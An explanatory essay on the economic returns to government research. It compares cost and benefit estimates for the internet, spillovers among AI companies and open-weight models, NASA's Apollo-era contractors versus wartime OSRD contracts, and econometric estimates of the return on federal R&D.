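Nobody budgeted for the internet as one project, so its cost depends on which programmes one includes. Larry Press published estimates in *Seeding Networks* (1996) and later reposted them, with their sources, in a mailing-list discussion called *Amount of funding from ARPA?* (2009). He puts the ARPANET at $25 million, CSNET at $5 million and the NSF's part at $94.5 million, for a total of $124.5 million. The NSF's part includes $57.9 million for the backbone, $30 million for connecting universities and colleges, and $6.6 million for international links.

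Greenstein estimates that the NSF alone spent about $200 million and knows of no precise estimate for ARPA. The ARPA office that funded most of the agency's internet work spent at most about $500 million between 1963 and 1986, and the internet was one of its many projects. If ARPA spent about as much as the NSF, the total would be about $400 million, over three times Press's figure.

Part of the gap comes from how one defines the ARPANET. In the same discussion, Cerf (2009) guessed that the ARPANET alone cost $50–70 million over about twenty years, and noted that ARPA's radio, satellite and internet programmes were part of the same research. He also asked whether Press had included yearly operating costs. Press had taken the figure from a 1990 history and no longer remembered what it covered, but accepted that it must have used a narrow definition. Most of the difference between the NSF figures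 probably arises because Press counts lines and connections, while Greenstein's $200 million covers all of the NSF's investment in internet technology.

Both estimates also depend on what counts as "the internet". The wider federal programme for research networks cost $114.4 million in the 1993 fiscal year alone, nearly as much as Press's total for more than two decades. Press also lists $8 billion for SAGE, an air-defence computer system that began in the 1950s. He excludes it from the internet's cost but says it trained most of the country's programmers at the time, which surely helped some of the later researchers.

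### Can one free program justify the research?

Greenstein and Frank Nagle tried to measure one benefit in a 2014 paper on Apache, a free program that sends web pages to people's browsers. Volunteers developed it from software written at an NSF-funded supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois. Official statistics miss almost all of its value because nobody pays for it. Greenstein and Nagle scanned a 1% sample of US internet addresses to see how many web servers ran Apache, and worked out what users would have paid for comparable commercial software. They estimated its value at between $2 billion and $12 billion nationwide, and inferred that Apache alone could justify the public spending on the internet.

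Most of the money was spent decades before Apache reached that value, so a fair test has to allow for the delay. The table is based on the assumption that the public could otherwise have earned 7% a year for 25 years, which would turn each dollar into about $5.43.

| Estimate of public cost | As spent | After 25 years at 7% | Apache's value as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press's total | $124.5 million | $0.68 billion | 3 to 18 |
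| NSF $200 million, ARPA the same | $400 million | $2.2 billion | 0.9 to 5.5 |
| NSF $200 million, ARPA's whole computing office | $700 million | $3.8 billion | 0.5 to 3.2 |

The inference holds comfortably on Press's figures, but with the higher costs it holds only if Apache's value is above the bottom of the range.

The $2–12 billion may also overstate the spillover. Some people who used Apache for free would not have paid the commercial price. The volunteers gave up time they could have spent on other work. CERN also gave away a web server, so without Apache many sites would probably have used another free program. Part of the credit belongs to CERN and the Illinois centre, whose budgets are not in the table. On the other hand, the spillover could be larger than estimated, because many users might have paid more than the commercial price and Apache kept improving.

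A later study, *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2021), found that statistics had missed more than $4.5 billion of web server software in American organisations between 2001 and 2018. This is a similar order of magnitude to the earlier figure, but not a direct check on it, because the study covered more than Apache.

Apache by itself therefore doesn't settle the matter, but the comparison counts the whole cost of the network and the value of only one program that ran on it. Adding even a small part of the value people get from email, search and online shopping would make the research look like an excellent investment. Press goes much further, arguing that the return on the internet would make ARPA and the NSF a successful "venture capitalist" even if one counted everything they had ever invested. That may be true of the internet as a whole,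 but the Apache figures don't come close to showing it, since the NSF alone now spends billions of dollars a year. The total would also have to include ARPA's failures, and Greenstein lists artificial intelligence among the fields that disappointed.

### What AI companies keep, and what leaks out

ARPA let few people use its network but shared the methods behind it, whereas the leading AI companies let hundreds of millions of people use their models but keep most of their methods secret. Google published the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. But OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety.

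Secrecy has not allowed the leading AI companies to get very far ahead. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research institute that tracks AI progress, examines whether companies with about a tenth of the leaders' computing power can compete. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Yet open-weight models have stayed a fairly constant distance behind the best closed ones, and the best of them trail by some months. Their developers might have kept up partly by doing good research of their own, so the lag alone doesn't measure how much knowledge has leaked from the leaders.

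Reimplementations give clearer evidence of spillovers. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several other developers had similar models within months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained its version, R1, with about a tenth of the computing used for o1. Knowing that something works helps competitors decide which experiments to pay for.

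People also carry knowledge when they change jobs. Some researchers have moved from OpenAI to Mistral, a French developer of open models, but many others have moved from universities to the richest companies. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Researchers at the leading companies also read the academic literature and can copy whatever DeepSeek and others publish. So knowledge spills over both to and from the leading companies, and some of it goes from publicly funded universities to companies that publish little in return.

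Distillation probably helps the followers most. A developer sends a strong model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The developer doesn't need the strong model's weights or any knowledge of how its owner built it. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's answers.

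Distillation works better when the model that learns is larger. R1 scores 97.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 71.5% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters, nearly as many as R1 uses for each token, scores 94.3% and 62.1%. One with 1.5 billion still scores 83.9% on MATH but only 33.8% on GPQA, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. Small models seem to learn a way of solving problems much more easily than a large store of knowledge. Epoch AI's author guesses that distillation can cut the computing needed for broadly similar abilities several-fold, but doubts it can make up for a tenfold gap.

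These AI spillovers are weaker than the one from TCP/IP. MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs. Some of those experiments are surely new research, but followers could presumably skip many of the others if the leaders' methods were as available as Berkeley's source code was. Distillation also depends on access that the owner can withdraw, for example by keeping its strongest model for its own use or selling it only to selected customers. And AI has no close equivalent of the gain from connecting networks, since a chatbot doesn't automatically become more useful to one person when another signs up.

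### Why some companies give models away

Open-weight models are the closest AI equivalent to Berkeley's Unix, though most are less open. Their owners usually withhold much of the training data and often some of the training recipe, so anyone who wants to build a better model from scratch has to work out the missing parts.

No government agency requires companies to release these models. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to explain why companies do so. They studied 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, OpenAI and Alibaba's Qwen team between July 2023 and October 2025. They scored each model's openness from 0 to 1 based on its weights, licence, training data and design. They measured adoption by counting how many developers built on each model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

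In their theory, a company opens a model up to the point where going a little further would cost as much as it brings in:

Y = φX₁ + νX₂

Y is the cost to the company of making its model slightly more open, mainly through the help this gives rivals. X₁ is how many more developers would adopt the model now, some of whom bring in money through related services such as cloud hosting. X₂ is how much those developers would improve the company's next model through their data, bug reports and adapted versions. φ and ν are the values the company puts on X₁ and X₂.

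Jamison and Yu found that the immediate gains from open release cover less than half the cost, so companies must be releasing models mostly to improve later ones. They estimate that a hundred more developers building on a model raise the quality of its successor by 0.05, on a scale where the typical model scores about 0.17. If this is right, the spillovers go both ways, since outside developers get a model they didn't pay to train and the owner gets some of their work for free.

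The result is fragile, however. The cost of openness can't be observed, so Jamison and Yu assumed that φ was 2.5 and chose the cost curve that best fitted the companies' actual choices. They then used that curve to estimate φ and got 0.03, about eighty times less. They tried repeating the two steps until the values agreed, but the process was unstable, so they kept the mismatch. The long-run term could also reflect motives that the theory leaves out, such as prestige or government policy. The estimated effect on later models is based on only 62 pairs of successive models and just meets the loosest of the usual thresholds for statistical significance.

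Their data on adoption are more direct, and less encouraging for future spillovers. Openness attracts fewer additional developers as models get better, possibly because the best ones are too expensive for most people to run. Above a quality score of about 0.43, greater openness is associated with lower adoption. The best model in the sample scored 0.575. Companies also tended to be less open as their models approached the frontier, where they could earn more by selling access.

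Several companies have already changed their position on open models. Mark Zuckerberg published an essay in July 2024 arguing for them, but by April 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed at first and offer open versions "eventually". Alibaba showed signs of moving in the same direction. Baidu abandoned its commitment to closed models, citing DeepSeek's example. A company that is behind has more to gain from openness than one that is ahead, so open models may well keep appearing. But the company that publishes the best one today may have good reason to stop once it catches up.

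## The space programme: growth among contractors, little beyond them

NASA spent far more than the government's early chip buyers or the agencies that paid for the internet, and most of the money went to private firms. In 1965 NASA employed 34,300 people, and its contractors had 376,700 working for it. If big missions make the rest of the economy more productive, the effect should be easy to see in the space programme. In *Space exploration and economic growth*, Corrado, Cropper and Rao say that many people believe in this effect but there is little evidence for it. The best recent study finds that contractors grew a lot but their neighbours gained almost nothing.

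### How a contract could help the neighbours

An engineer who learns to make very reliable valves for a rocket may later take that skill to a pump maker. A supplier may also improve because NASA is a demanding customer. The Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the Saturn rockets, told contractors to abandon the mass-production mindset of accepting some errors and to get each part right the first time. A firm that learned to do that might also make better parts for its other customers.

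Firms also gain from being close to one another because they can share specialised workers and suppliers, an effect economists call agglomeration. Houston looked like a promising case, because more than 125 technology firms active in the space business had opened offices there within five years after NASA opened its centre for crewed spaceflight.

But a contract can raise a town's output without making its firms more productive. If a contractor goes from 1,000 workers to 1,400, buys 40% more machinery and produces 40% more, its total factor productivity hasn't changed. Timing helps to distinguish extra demand from the spread of know-how. Extra demand fades when the spending does, but know-how takes time to spread, so its benefits should grow for years afterwards.

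### What Kantor and Whalley measured

NASA looked for the strongest firms it could find, and those firms might have grown anyway, so a simple comparison of places with and without contracts would overstate the programme's benefits. To get round this, the economists Shawn Kantor of Florida State University and Alexander Whalley of the University of Calgary, in *Moonshot* (2023), used the CIA's declassified estimates of Soviet space technology as a description of what a country needs to get into space. Soviet engineers had their own strengths and shared little with Americans, so their choices had little to do with which American firms were about to do well.

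Kantor and Whalley then compared the text of the CIA documents with American patents from before 1958. The closest matches included patents on satellites, orbital devices and pop-up fins. They classed an industry in a county as highly space-capable if its patents' similarity to the CIA documents was above the median. Their data came from manufacturing censuses between 1947 and 1992 and covered 86 urban counties and 19 broad industries. They defined the space industries as transport equipment and electronics, which received 89% of NASA's spending on contractors.

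The analysis compares the years before and after 1958, the more and less capable places, and the space industries and all others. This removes any growth that was happening anyway in Los Angeles, or everywhere in electronics. The more capable places showed no head start in 1947 or 1954.

| Effect on space industries in capable places | 1959–72 | 1973–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Value added | +42% | +46% |
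| Employment | +52% | +43% |
| Capital | +36% | +75% |
| Total factor productivity | −4% | −2% |

These percentages are converted from the logarithmic estimates in the 2023 working paper. Apart from the 75% rise in capital after 1972, the gains are close to the 35–50% that Kantor gave for the published version in a 2025 interview with both economists, the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers*. Neither productivity figure differs reliably from zero, and the margins of error are narrow enough that a gain above about 2% in the first period or 4% in the second is unlikely. Kantor and Whalley also found no spillover to other industries in the same county or to neighbouring counties. The effects in the late 1980s and early 1990s were not much bigger than those in the 1960s and 1970s, which is evidence against a slow spread of know-how.

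Some of the local growth came from people moving in. Kantor and Whalley followed inventors through their patents and found that those in space industries moved towards the capable counties. Only a tenth of the 6,000 scientists, engineers and administrators at NASA's new centre in Houston were local. Although such moves could make the national gain smaller than the local one, Kantor and Whalley estimate that the two were about the same, because space activity in other counties had no clear effect on a county's own industry. This is one of their weaker results, as the margin of error for value added after 1972 runs from a loss of about 25% to a gain of about 7%.

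Another problem is that the productivity measure uses revenue, so it mixes up how much a firm produces with what it charges. This matters especially for NASA's contractors. *Defining innovatisation* (Cornet, Chavy-Macdonald and Foray, 2026), a study of how the space industry became commercial, describes the usual early Apollo contract as "cost-plus-fixed-fee", meaning that NASA paid whatever the work cost plus a set profit. A contractor that found a cheaper way to build a tank would have billed less, so its revenue per worker might have looked no better. The contractors may therefore have improved more than the figures suggest. But this can't explain the missing gains among their neighbours, most of whom sold to ordinary customers.

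Kantor and Whalley call their estimate of spillovers a lower bound. They looked only at contractors, leaving out NASA's own laboratories and the universities it funded, which probably did more basic research. They also left out benefits abroad and everything outside manufacturing, and price statistics tend to miss new and better products. Their analysis doesn't consider how the government raised the money, and the same spending might have had a larger effect in a weaker economy than that of the 1960s.

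A comparison between counties also cannot detect a benefit that reaches every county at once, such as the cheaper chips that Apollo's orders helped to bring about. Kantor and Whalley also ran a cruder test on national totals and found that the NASA industries became larger after Sputnik but no more productive than other industries. This result makes a large hidden gain in those industries less likely, but the test would miss a gain shared by chip buyers everywhere.

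### Why the multiplier fell from 1.6 to 0.3

In 2023 Kantor and Whalley reported a fiscal multiplier of 1.6 for NASA's payments to contractors. They compared this with a typical estimate of 1.8 for other government spending in a local area and concluded that the space race had worked about as well as ordinary spending. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025), the version published in the *American Economic Review*, describes the effects as "only modest" in its abstract, and Whalley put the multiplier at about 0.3 in the interview. A summary from Florida State University (2026) compares this with 0.6–0.8 for government spending in general. The estimated multiplier therefore fell from roughly that of ordinary spending to half or less, while the estimated growth of the contractors hardly changed.

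The interview and the abstract don't explain the revision, but the 2023 formula contains two steps that look like the main causes. The formula was:

multiplier = (0.35 × average value added × ratio of output to value added) ÷ (1.24 × average NASA spending)

Being a capable place had an estimated effect of 0.35 on value added and 1.24 on NASA spending. The final figure was about $80 million in 1958 prices.

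The first possible problem with the multiplier is its use of the ratio of output to value added. Total output counts a component when the supplier sells it and again as part of the finished spacecraft, whereas GDP counts it once. In American manufacturing at the time, output was about twice value added, so removing the ratio from the calculation cuts the multiplier from 1.6 to about 0.8.

The other is reading 0.35 and 1.24 as rises of 35% and 124%. They come from roughly logarithmic scales, on which 0.35 means a rise of 42% and 1.24 a rise of about 246%. Correcting both figures makes the extra value added a fifth larger and the extra spending twice as large, which lowers the multiplier to just under 0.5.

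That accounts for most of the gap to 0.3. The rest could come from the many county-industries that received nothing from NASA. Kantor and Whalley used a scale that allows for zeros, but in 2024 the economists Jiafeng Chen and Jonathan Roth showed that results on such scales can depend on the unit, for example whether one counts in dollars or thousands of dollars. All this is a reconstruction, and Kantor and Whalley may have changed other things too.

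The multiplier can be as low as 0.3, even though the government is buying a dollar's worth of work, because contractors bought parts from other places and some of their engineers would otherwise have made something else. The data cover only the main contracts, so work that a California contractor passed on to an Ohio firm counts as spending in California and output in Ohio. The true national figure could therefore be higher than 0.3, though the published paper treats the local and national effects as similar.

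The working paper also gave a social return of 77% a year, far above the 7% or so that investors usually earn on risky assets. That figure relied on the same estimates of output, so it probably doesn't hold after the revision. It was probably too high anyway, because if productivity didn't rise, the extra output came from extra people and machines, and society gained only what they produced beyond what they would have produced elsewhere.

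### The wartime programme that did seed clusters

Other government research contracts have had much wider effects. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD) signed more than 2,200 contracts with firms and universities for work on radar, early computing, penicillin and much else. They totalled just over $9 billion in today's money, less than a fifth of what NASA spent in 1966 alone. Gross and Sampat (2020), in *America, Jump-started*, collected all the contracts and followed patenting in each county and field from 1930 to 1970.

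Before the war, patenting in places that later received a lot of OSRD money had followed the same trend as elsewhere. By 1970 the most heavily funded places were producing 40–50% more patents a year than places that received no OSRD money. In Middlesex County, Massachusetts, the centre of radar research, electronics patents rose almost 30-fold during the war, fell back nearly to their old level, then grew to ten times the pre-war level by 1960. Most of this later growth did not come from the wartime contractors. New firms started up, others moved in, and patenting spread across more organisations. Related fields in the same county gained too, though less. Gross and Sampat also found more new firms and more jobs in the related industries.

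Some of this could have come at the expense of other parts of the country, as with NASA's inventors. To check, Gross and Sampat compared the United States with other countries and found that, by 1970, American patenting had grown over 50% more than foreign patenting in the fields with the most wartime funding. This is good evidence that the country's invention changed direction, but a shift towards electronics doesn't necessarily mean more invention overall.

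The two studies measure different outcomes, which may explain part of the contrast. Gross and Sampat count patents, new firms and jobs, while the disappointing result for NASA is about productivity. NASA's contractors also did very well on jobs. But new firms outside the original contractors were central to the OSRD effect, and Kantor and Whalley found no growth in neighbouring industries, so the difference seems real.

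The most convincing explanation is that the wartime contracts paid for newer knowledge. OSRD's researchers worked on technologies that barely existed in 1940, when Washington funded little research outside agriculture. Kantor says that the space race mostly "cobbled together" existing ideas and sped up their development. A 1972 survey of space scientists likewise found that most of NASA's contributions to technology were incremental. NASA accounted for 256 patents in 1969, about one American patent in 260. At the height of the war, the government funded the research behind nearly one in eight. The NASA count misses some inventions that contractors kept the rights to, but surely not enough to close that gap.

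Who received the money probably also mattered. Universities, which were central to the wartime effort, publish their work and train people who then leave. They received only 2–4% of NASA's awards between 1963 and 1971, according to Cornet and colleagues, while industry received 70–80%. Ten companies took almost 70% of the contract money in 1965. NASA generally owned the resulting inventions, and contractors had little reason to make them cheap because NASA would cover the cost. From 1962 the agency switched to contracts that rewarded savings and punctuality. It had about 200 such contracts by 1966, but Cornet and colleagues find little sign that they made contractors more efficient.

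OSRD's closure may also have helped, because its scientists and engineers had to find other uses for what they knew when the war ended. NASA's contractors didn't have to. According to the 2023 estimates, the capable places received about as much extra NASA money after 1972 as during the race to the Moon, and a firm with a steady government customer has less need to look for a civilian one. This explanation is harder to test than the others, and the two programmes differ in so many ways that nobody can say how much each difference contributes.

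NASA's clusters may also have produced benefits too late for Kantor and Whalley to observe. Gaetani and Whalley (2026), in *Old Space, New Space*, date the largest surge in space patents to the 1990s, and the regions that led after Apollo still lead. But the surge came when policy created markets for space services, and established aerospace firms accounted for most of it. The surge therefore looks more like a response to new customers than a delayed benefit of the Moon landing.

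### The claim that each NASA dollar returned several more

A 1971 study by the Midwest Research Institute credited $25 billion of civilian space research between 1959 and 1969 with $181 billion of output by 1987, both in 1958 prices. The study assumed that space research had the same return as the average research dollar, so it is not evidence about NASA in particular. NASA's defenders have often said that every dollar spent on space came back several times over, and the figure of seven dollars comes from this study.

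NASA then hired the forecasting firm Chase Econometrics to measure the effect directly. Evans (1976), in *The Economic Impact of NASA R&D Spending*, estimated how NASA's research budget and other factors had affected productivity growth, and used the result in a model of the American economy. In that model, extra spending raises demand at once, but better technology makes little difference until the fifth year. Evans put the return at 43% a year. He projected that an extra $1 billion a year from 1975 would make national output $23 billion a year higher by 1984. Later summaries converted this into $14 for each dollar spent.

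The weakness is in the first step. The study covered 1960 to 1974, when NASA's budget rose steeply once and then fell. American productivity also grew quickly in the 1960s and more slowly in the 1970s, for many possible reasons. With only one rise and fall in so few years, the study can't separate NASA's influence from that of anything else that peaked in the 1960s. In *NASA Report May Overstate the Economic Benefits of Research and Development Spending* (1977), Congress's auditors at GAO accepted the study as useful exploratory work but not as a full evaluation. Kantor and Whalley had hundreds of county-industries to compare and a way of choosing them that didn't depend on NASA, so their result deserves far more weight.

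More recent estimates instead add up what contractors, their suppliers and their employees spend. NASA reported that it generated more than $75 billion of output in the 2023 fiscal year, on a budget of about $25 billion. That figure is total output, with the double counting described above, and it doesn't subtract what the same people would have produced without NASA. Almost any agency that buys American goods could report a similar ratio.

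NASA also counts "spin-off" products, and has described more than 2,000 of them in an annual publication since 1976. Some are useful products of its research, such as the foam now used in mattresses, which came from work on aircraft seats. But the list includes technologies that NASA only helped develop. Magnetic resonance imaging, which Kantor and Whalley give as an example of what the agency counts, came mainly from physicists and chemists working on other problems, and NASA contributed to processing the images. The count also doesn't measure how much each product is worth or how much later it would have appeared without NASA. Popular lists are less reliable still, since they often credit NASA with Teflon, Velcro and the drink Tang, though the agency says it invented none of them.

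### Some of the money goes into pay

Even when a government pays for real research, it may get less than the budget suggests. The economist Austan Goolsbee pointed out in a 1998 paper that most research spending goes to salaries and that the number of trained scientists and engineers changes slowly. A sudden increase in funding therefore bids up their pay. If a government raises spending on research salaries by 10% and pay rises by 3% as a result, the country gets only about 7% more research, and private laboratories have to pay the higher rate too.

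Goolsbee found in American wage data that government research spending significantly raised the pay of scientists and engineers, especially in fields close to defence such as physics and aeronautical engineering. He concluded that the usual estimates of what research policy achieves could be 30–50% too high. Higher pay benefits the scientists and in time draws more students into the field. But a crash programme like Apollo has to hire most of its engineers before those students graduate, so some of its work replaces research that other employers would have done.

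### What a data centre does for its neighbours

AI data centres are even less likely than NASA's contractors to raise local productivity, because so few people work in them. Virginia has more of them than anywhere else in the world. In 2024 the state legislature's audit commission found that a typical 250,000-square-foot building employs about 50 people full-time, roughly half of them contract workers. Up to 1,500 may work on the site at the height of construction. The commission estimated that the industry supported 74,000 jobs in the state, but most of the benefit came from construction.

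Fifty technicians can't spread much know-how by changing jobs. The most advanced equipment arrives finished, much of it from abroad, so local suppliers have little chance to learn by making it. Users reach the servers over the network, so a business next door to a data centre gets the same chatbot as one a thousand miles away. Northern Virginia does have a cluster, which grew up around early internet exchanges, but the firms that gain from being there are mostly other data centres.

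The clearest local gain is tax revenue. In the Virginia localities with established data-centre industries, revenue from data centres made up as much as 31% of the local government's income. That can pay for schools or lower other taxes, which benefits people who didn't invest in the data centres, provided that tax breaks don't give too much of it away. But data-centre construction also competes with other projects for electricians and other skilled workers, much as the government laboratories Goolsbee described competed for physicists. Furman's figures for the past year show other construction shrinking while data centres grew. A county that gains 1,500 building jobs for a year or two may be taking many of the workers from housing or factories nearby.

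If AI spending produces clusters like those of the Second World War, they are more likely to form around the researchers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and many smaller firms in San Francisco have hired from both. But pay for AI researchers has risen steeply, so some of the extra money is buying the same people at a higher price. The companies have also hired many of them away from universities, the places most likely to publish what they learn.

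### What a state AI mission could add

In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a government AI programme that its supporters compare with Apollo. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data on one platform, and to train AI models there for work on energy, materials and other fields. The department says it aims to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Its first round of awards, the following month, totalled a little over $320 million, which Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spend in about four hours.

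Genesis's small budget isn't a serious objection, since OSRD and the early internet were cheap too. Like OSRD, and unlike Apollo, it could add things companies have little reason to pay for, such as well-organised data from decades of government experiments and models for fields with few customers. But its industrial partners include Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which need no help to enter the field. The order also calls for rules on who owns the resulting inventions and on protecting trade secrets. If those rules let the partners keep most of what they learn, the programme could, like NASA's, mainly benefit a few large contractors.

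Kantor and Whalley advise governments to judge a mission by whether its goal is worth the cost, without counting on spillovers. That was a reasonable test for a Moon landing, which people could value for its own sake. The test is much harder for Genesis to meet, because its goal is a general rise in research productivity, and it will have failed if the benefits stay with the participating laboratories and companies. Gross and Sampat's results suggest watching whether universities and new firms get to use the platform and build on what it produces.

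## The average return on public research, failures included

People still cite the internet, the integrated circuit and the Moon landing because they worked. Governments have also paid for ambitious projects that didn't work, but few people mention those when defending a new one. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on each of ten projects. One produces $20 billion of benefits and the other nine produce nothing. On average the projects returned twice their cost, but someone who has heard only of the successful one will think they returned twenty times their cost. Clancy raises a related concern in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, that the results of careful studies of single programmes may not hold for public research in general.

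### Efforts that disappointed

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and understand ordinary speech. Engineers from the country's big electronics companies designed machines with many processors working in parallel. They relied on logic programming, in which the programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. The prototypes worked, but ordinary computers improved so quickly that hardly anyone wanted them. By 1992 the government had spent about $400 million, and it offered the software for free. The project did train many young researchers. It also alarmed the United States into starting Strategic Computing, on which the Pentagon spent about $1 billion over ten years without getting the thinking machines it had hoped for.

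Concorde cost a lot more. In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner and expected development to cost £150–170 million. By the time it carried its first paying passengers in 1976, they had spent over £1 billion, though inflation explains part of the increase. Other airlines dropped their options to buy it, and only 14 aircraft entered service, all with the two countries' state-owned airlines. Concorde flew until 2003, burning a great deal of fuel to save time for a small number of mostly rich passengers. Working together on it probably helped the two countries when they set up Airbus.

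In the early 1970s the United States planned a reactor at Clinch River, Tennessee, that would produce more nuclear fuel than it used. The estimated cost rose from about $400 million to several billion dollars, while uranium stayed cheap enough to make the reactor unnecessary. Congress ended the funding in 1983, after the project had spent more than $1 billion without building a reactor.

A list of failures is as biased as a list of successes, because people remember the spectacular cases of both. An estimate of the average return has to count all the spending, including the large amount that went to projects nobody remembers.

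### From budget changes to a rate of return

Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated the average return on American government research and development (R&D) since the Second World War. They recorded how much Congress granted each year from 1947 to 2019 for R&D at the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the National Science Foundation. These five agencies account for about 90% of federal research money. The Energy Department's total includes civilian nuclear research, so projects like Clinch River lower the estimated return.

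Fieldhouse and Mertens next had to separate cause from effect. If Congress raises research budgets in a recession, the recovery that follows can look like a result of the research. For every rise of at least 5% and every cut of at least 2.5%, after inflation, they read budget documents, committee reports, speeches and newspapers to find out why Congress had made the change. Of 257 such changes, they excluded 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus. Congress made the rest for other reasons, including Sputnik, President Nixon's "war on cancer" and long-term plans to cut the deficit.

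They then followed the economy for 15 years after each change, controlling for factors such as earlier productivity, private research and share prices in technology industries. After a rise in civilian research budgets, total factor productivity stayed flat for several years and then climbed slowly, with a statistically significant gain between about the eighth and the fifteenth year. The number of researchers and of new technical books rose earlier, within three to eight years, and valuable patents followed. This order is what one would expect if the research caused the gain.

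Fieldhouse and Mertens measure the effect relative to research capital, which is all past research spending minus an allowance of about 16% a year for knowledge going out of date. A budget increase that raised the government's research capital by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%. But state and local governments also built more schools, roads and sewers after these increases, and those make businesses more productive too. Subtracting their likely effect lowers the estimate to 0.11%.

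The elasticity becomes a rate of return once one knows how large the stock of research capital is. It has averaged about 6% of GDP. In an economy with a GDP of $10,000 billion, the stock would be $600 billion, and adding 1% to it would cost $6 billion. Productivity would rise by 0.11%, which is worth $11 billion a year. So

return = 0.11 ÷ 0.06 = $11 billion ÷ $6 billion ≈ 183% a year

Fieldhouse and Mertens calculate a return of 185% from unrounded figures. Estimating the return directly, rather than through the elasticity, gives 171%, with a margin of error from 107% to 222%. Their reliable estimates range from 140% to 210%, compared with 150–300% in an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D*.

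These are gross returns. Subtracting the 16% of research capital that goes out of date each year turns 171% into 155%. Keeping one dollar of research capital in place for ever takes a dollar now and 16 cents a year in upkeep, which comes to $3.29 in today's money at a 7% discount rate. The benefits, discounted at the same rate, are worth $24.43, so each dollar spent brings back $7.43. This is close to the seven dollars that NASA's defenders took from the 1971 study, but it rests on much better evidence.

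### How far to trust it

The estimate depends heavily on the late 1950s and early 1960s, when Cold War budgets grew fastest. Without those years, the result is only marginally significant. Without any of NASA's budget changes, the elasticity is still 0.11, with a wider range of 0.08 to 0.20. In the most demanding version of the test, where civilian and military research are estimated separately, an effect of zero can no longer be ruled out once NASA is excluded.

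NASA's budget changes on their own also predict a productivity gain of about 0.2%. This need not contradict Kantor and Whalley, who found no gain among the contractors' neighbours, because a national estimate can pick up wider gains that their comparison between counties would miss. But NASA's budget rose sharply only once, which weakens this estimate as it does the Chase Econometrics study of 1976, so the estimate without NASA is more convincing.

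A return this high is open to doubt. *The Social Returns to Public R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2025) compares it with other estimates. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues put the social return on private research at 55%, and Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers put the return on all American research, public and private, at 67%. Private research made up about 55% of the total, defence research 24% and civilian public research 21%. If civilian public research returns 171% and defence research returns nothing, private research has to return about 56% to bring the total to 67%, which is very close to the 55% that Bloom and colleagues found. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumption that defence research returns nothing.

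Public research would also be expected to do better than private research, because about 34 cents of every federal dollar for civilian R&D goes to basic research, against 6 cents of every private R&D dollar, and government agencies often try to spread the results. Some of the benefit also reaches other countries. In *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026) studied 69 other economies and found that their productivity rose too, mostly after increases in American civilian research. By their rough calculation, the worldwide return is twice the American one.

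### Does defence research pay off?

Fieldhouse and Mertens ran the same analysis on defence research and found no lasting gain in productivity. Their elasticity is −0.13, with a margin of error from −1.20 to 0.04. The data show no clear benefit within 15 years of a budget change, but the margin is too wide to conclude that defence research is useless. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy slows the spread of what military researchers learn. Defence money also goes to different work. Up to 66 cents of an extra defence dollar pays for developing particular products, while up to 32 cents of an extra civilian dollar pays for basic research. Civilian uses of military technology may also take longer than 15 years to appear.

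Two other studies find gains from defence research. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether companies spend more or less of their own money on research when the government also funds them to do some. It uses data on 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009, and on thousands of French firms from 1980 to 2015. Governments may favour industries that are already thriving or struggling, so Moretti and colleagues predicted each industry's defence money from the national defence research budget and the share that type of industry usually gets. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, American aerospace firms could expect much more research money than textile firms, for reasons unrelated to how either industry was doing.

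Moretti and colleagues found that when government-funded research in an industry rose by 10%, companies spent 5–6% more of their own money on research the following year. French industry data gave a smaller figure, about 3.5%. For American aerospace in 2002, they calculate that $3.0 billion of defence research drew in another $1.9 billion of private research. Companies in the same industry abroad also spent more, so American funding for chemicals research would raise research spending at German chemical firms too. They estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research between 2001 and 2004 added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

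Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025), in *The Long-Run Effects of Government Spending*, found larger gains over a much longer period. They used quarterly American data from 1890 to 2015 to trace what followed unexpected news about military spending. At first, each extra dollar raised output by about a dollar. This fiscal multiplier then fell below one for some years, while private investment and patenting declined, and reached 1.7 to 2 after 15 years. Ten years after a build-up began, research was the only kind of government spending that was still clearly higher, so they think it explains the late gain. They also studied sudden increases in public research spending, most of which had little to do with war news, and found even more lasting effects on output.

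The 125 years of data contain only about eight separate 15-year periods, so they provide less evidence than their length might suggest. The long-run gain remains if one leaves out any two of the First World War, the Second World War and the Korean War, but disappears if one leaves out all three.

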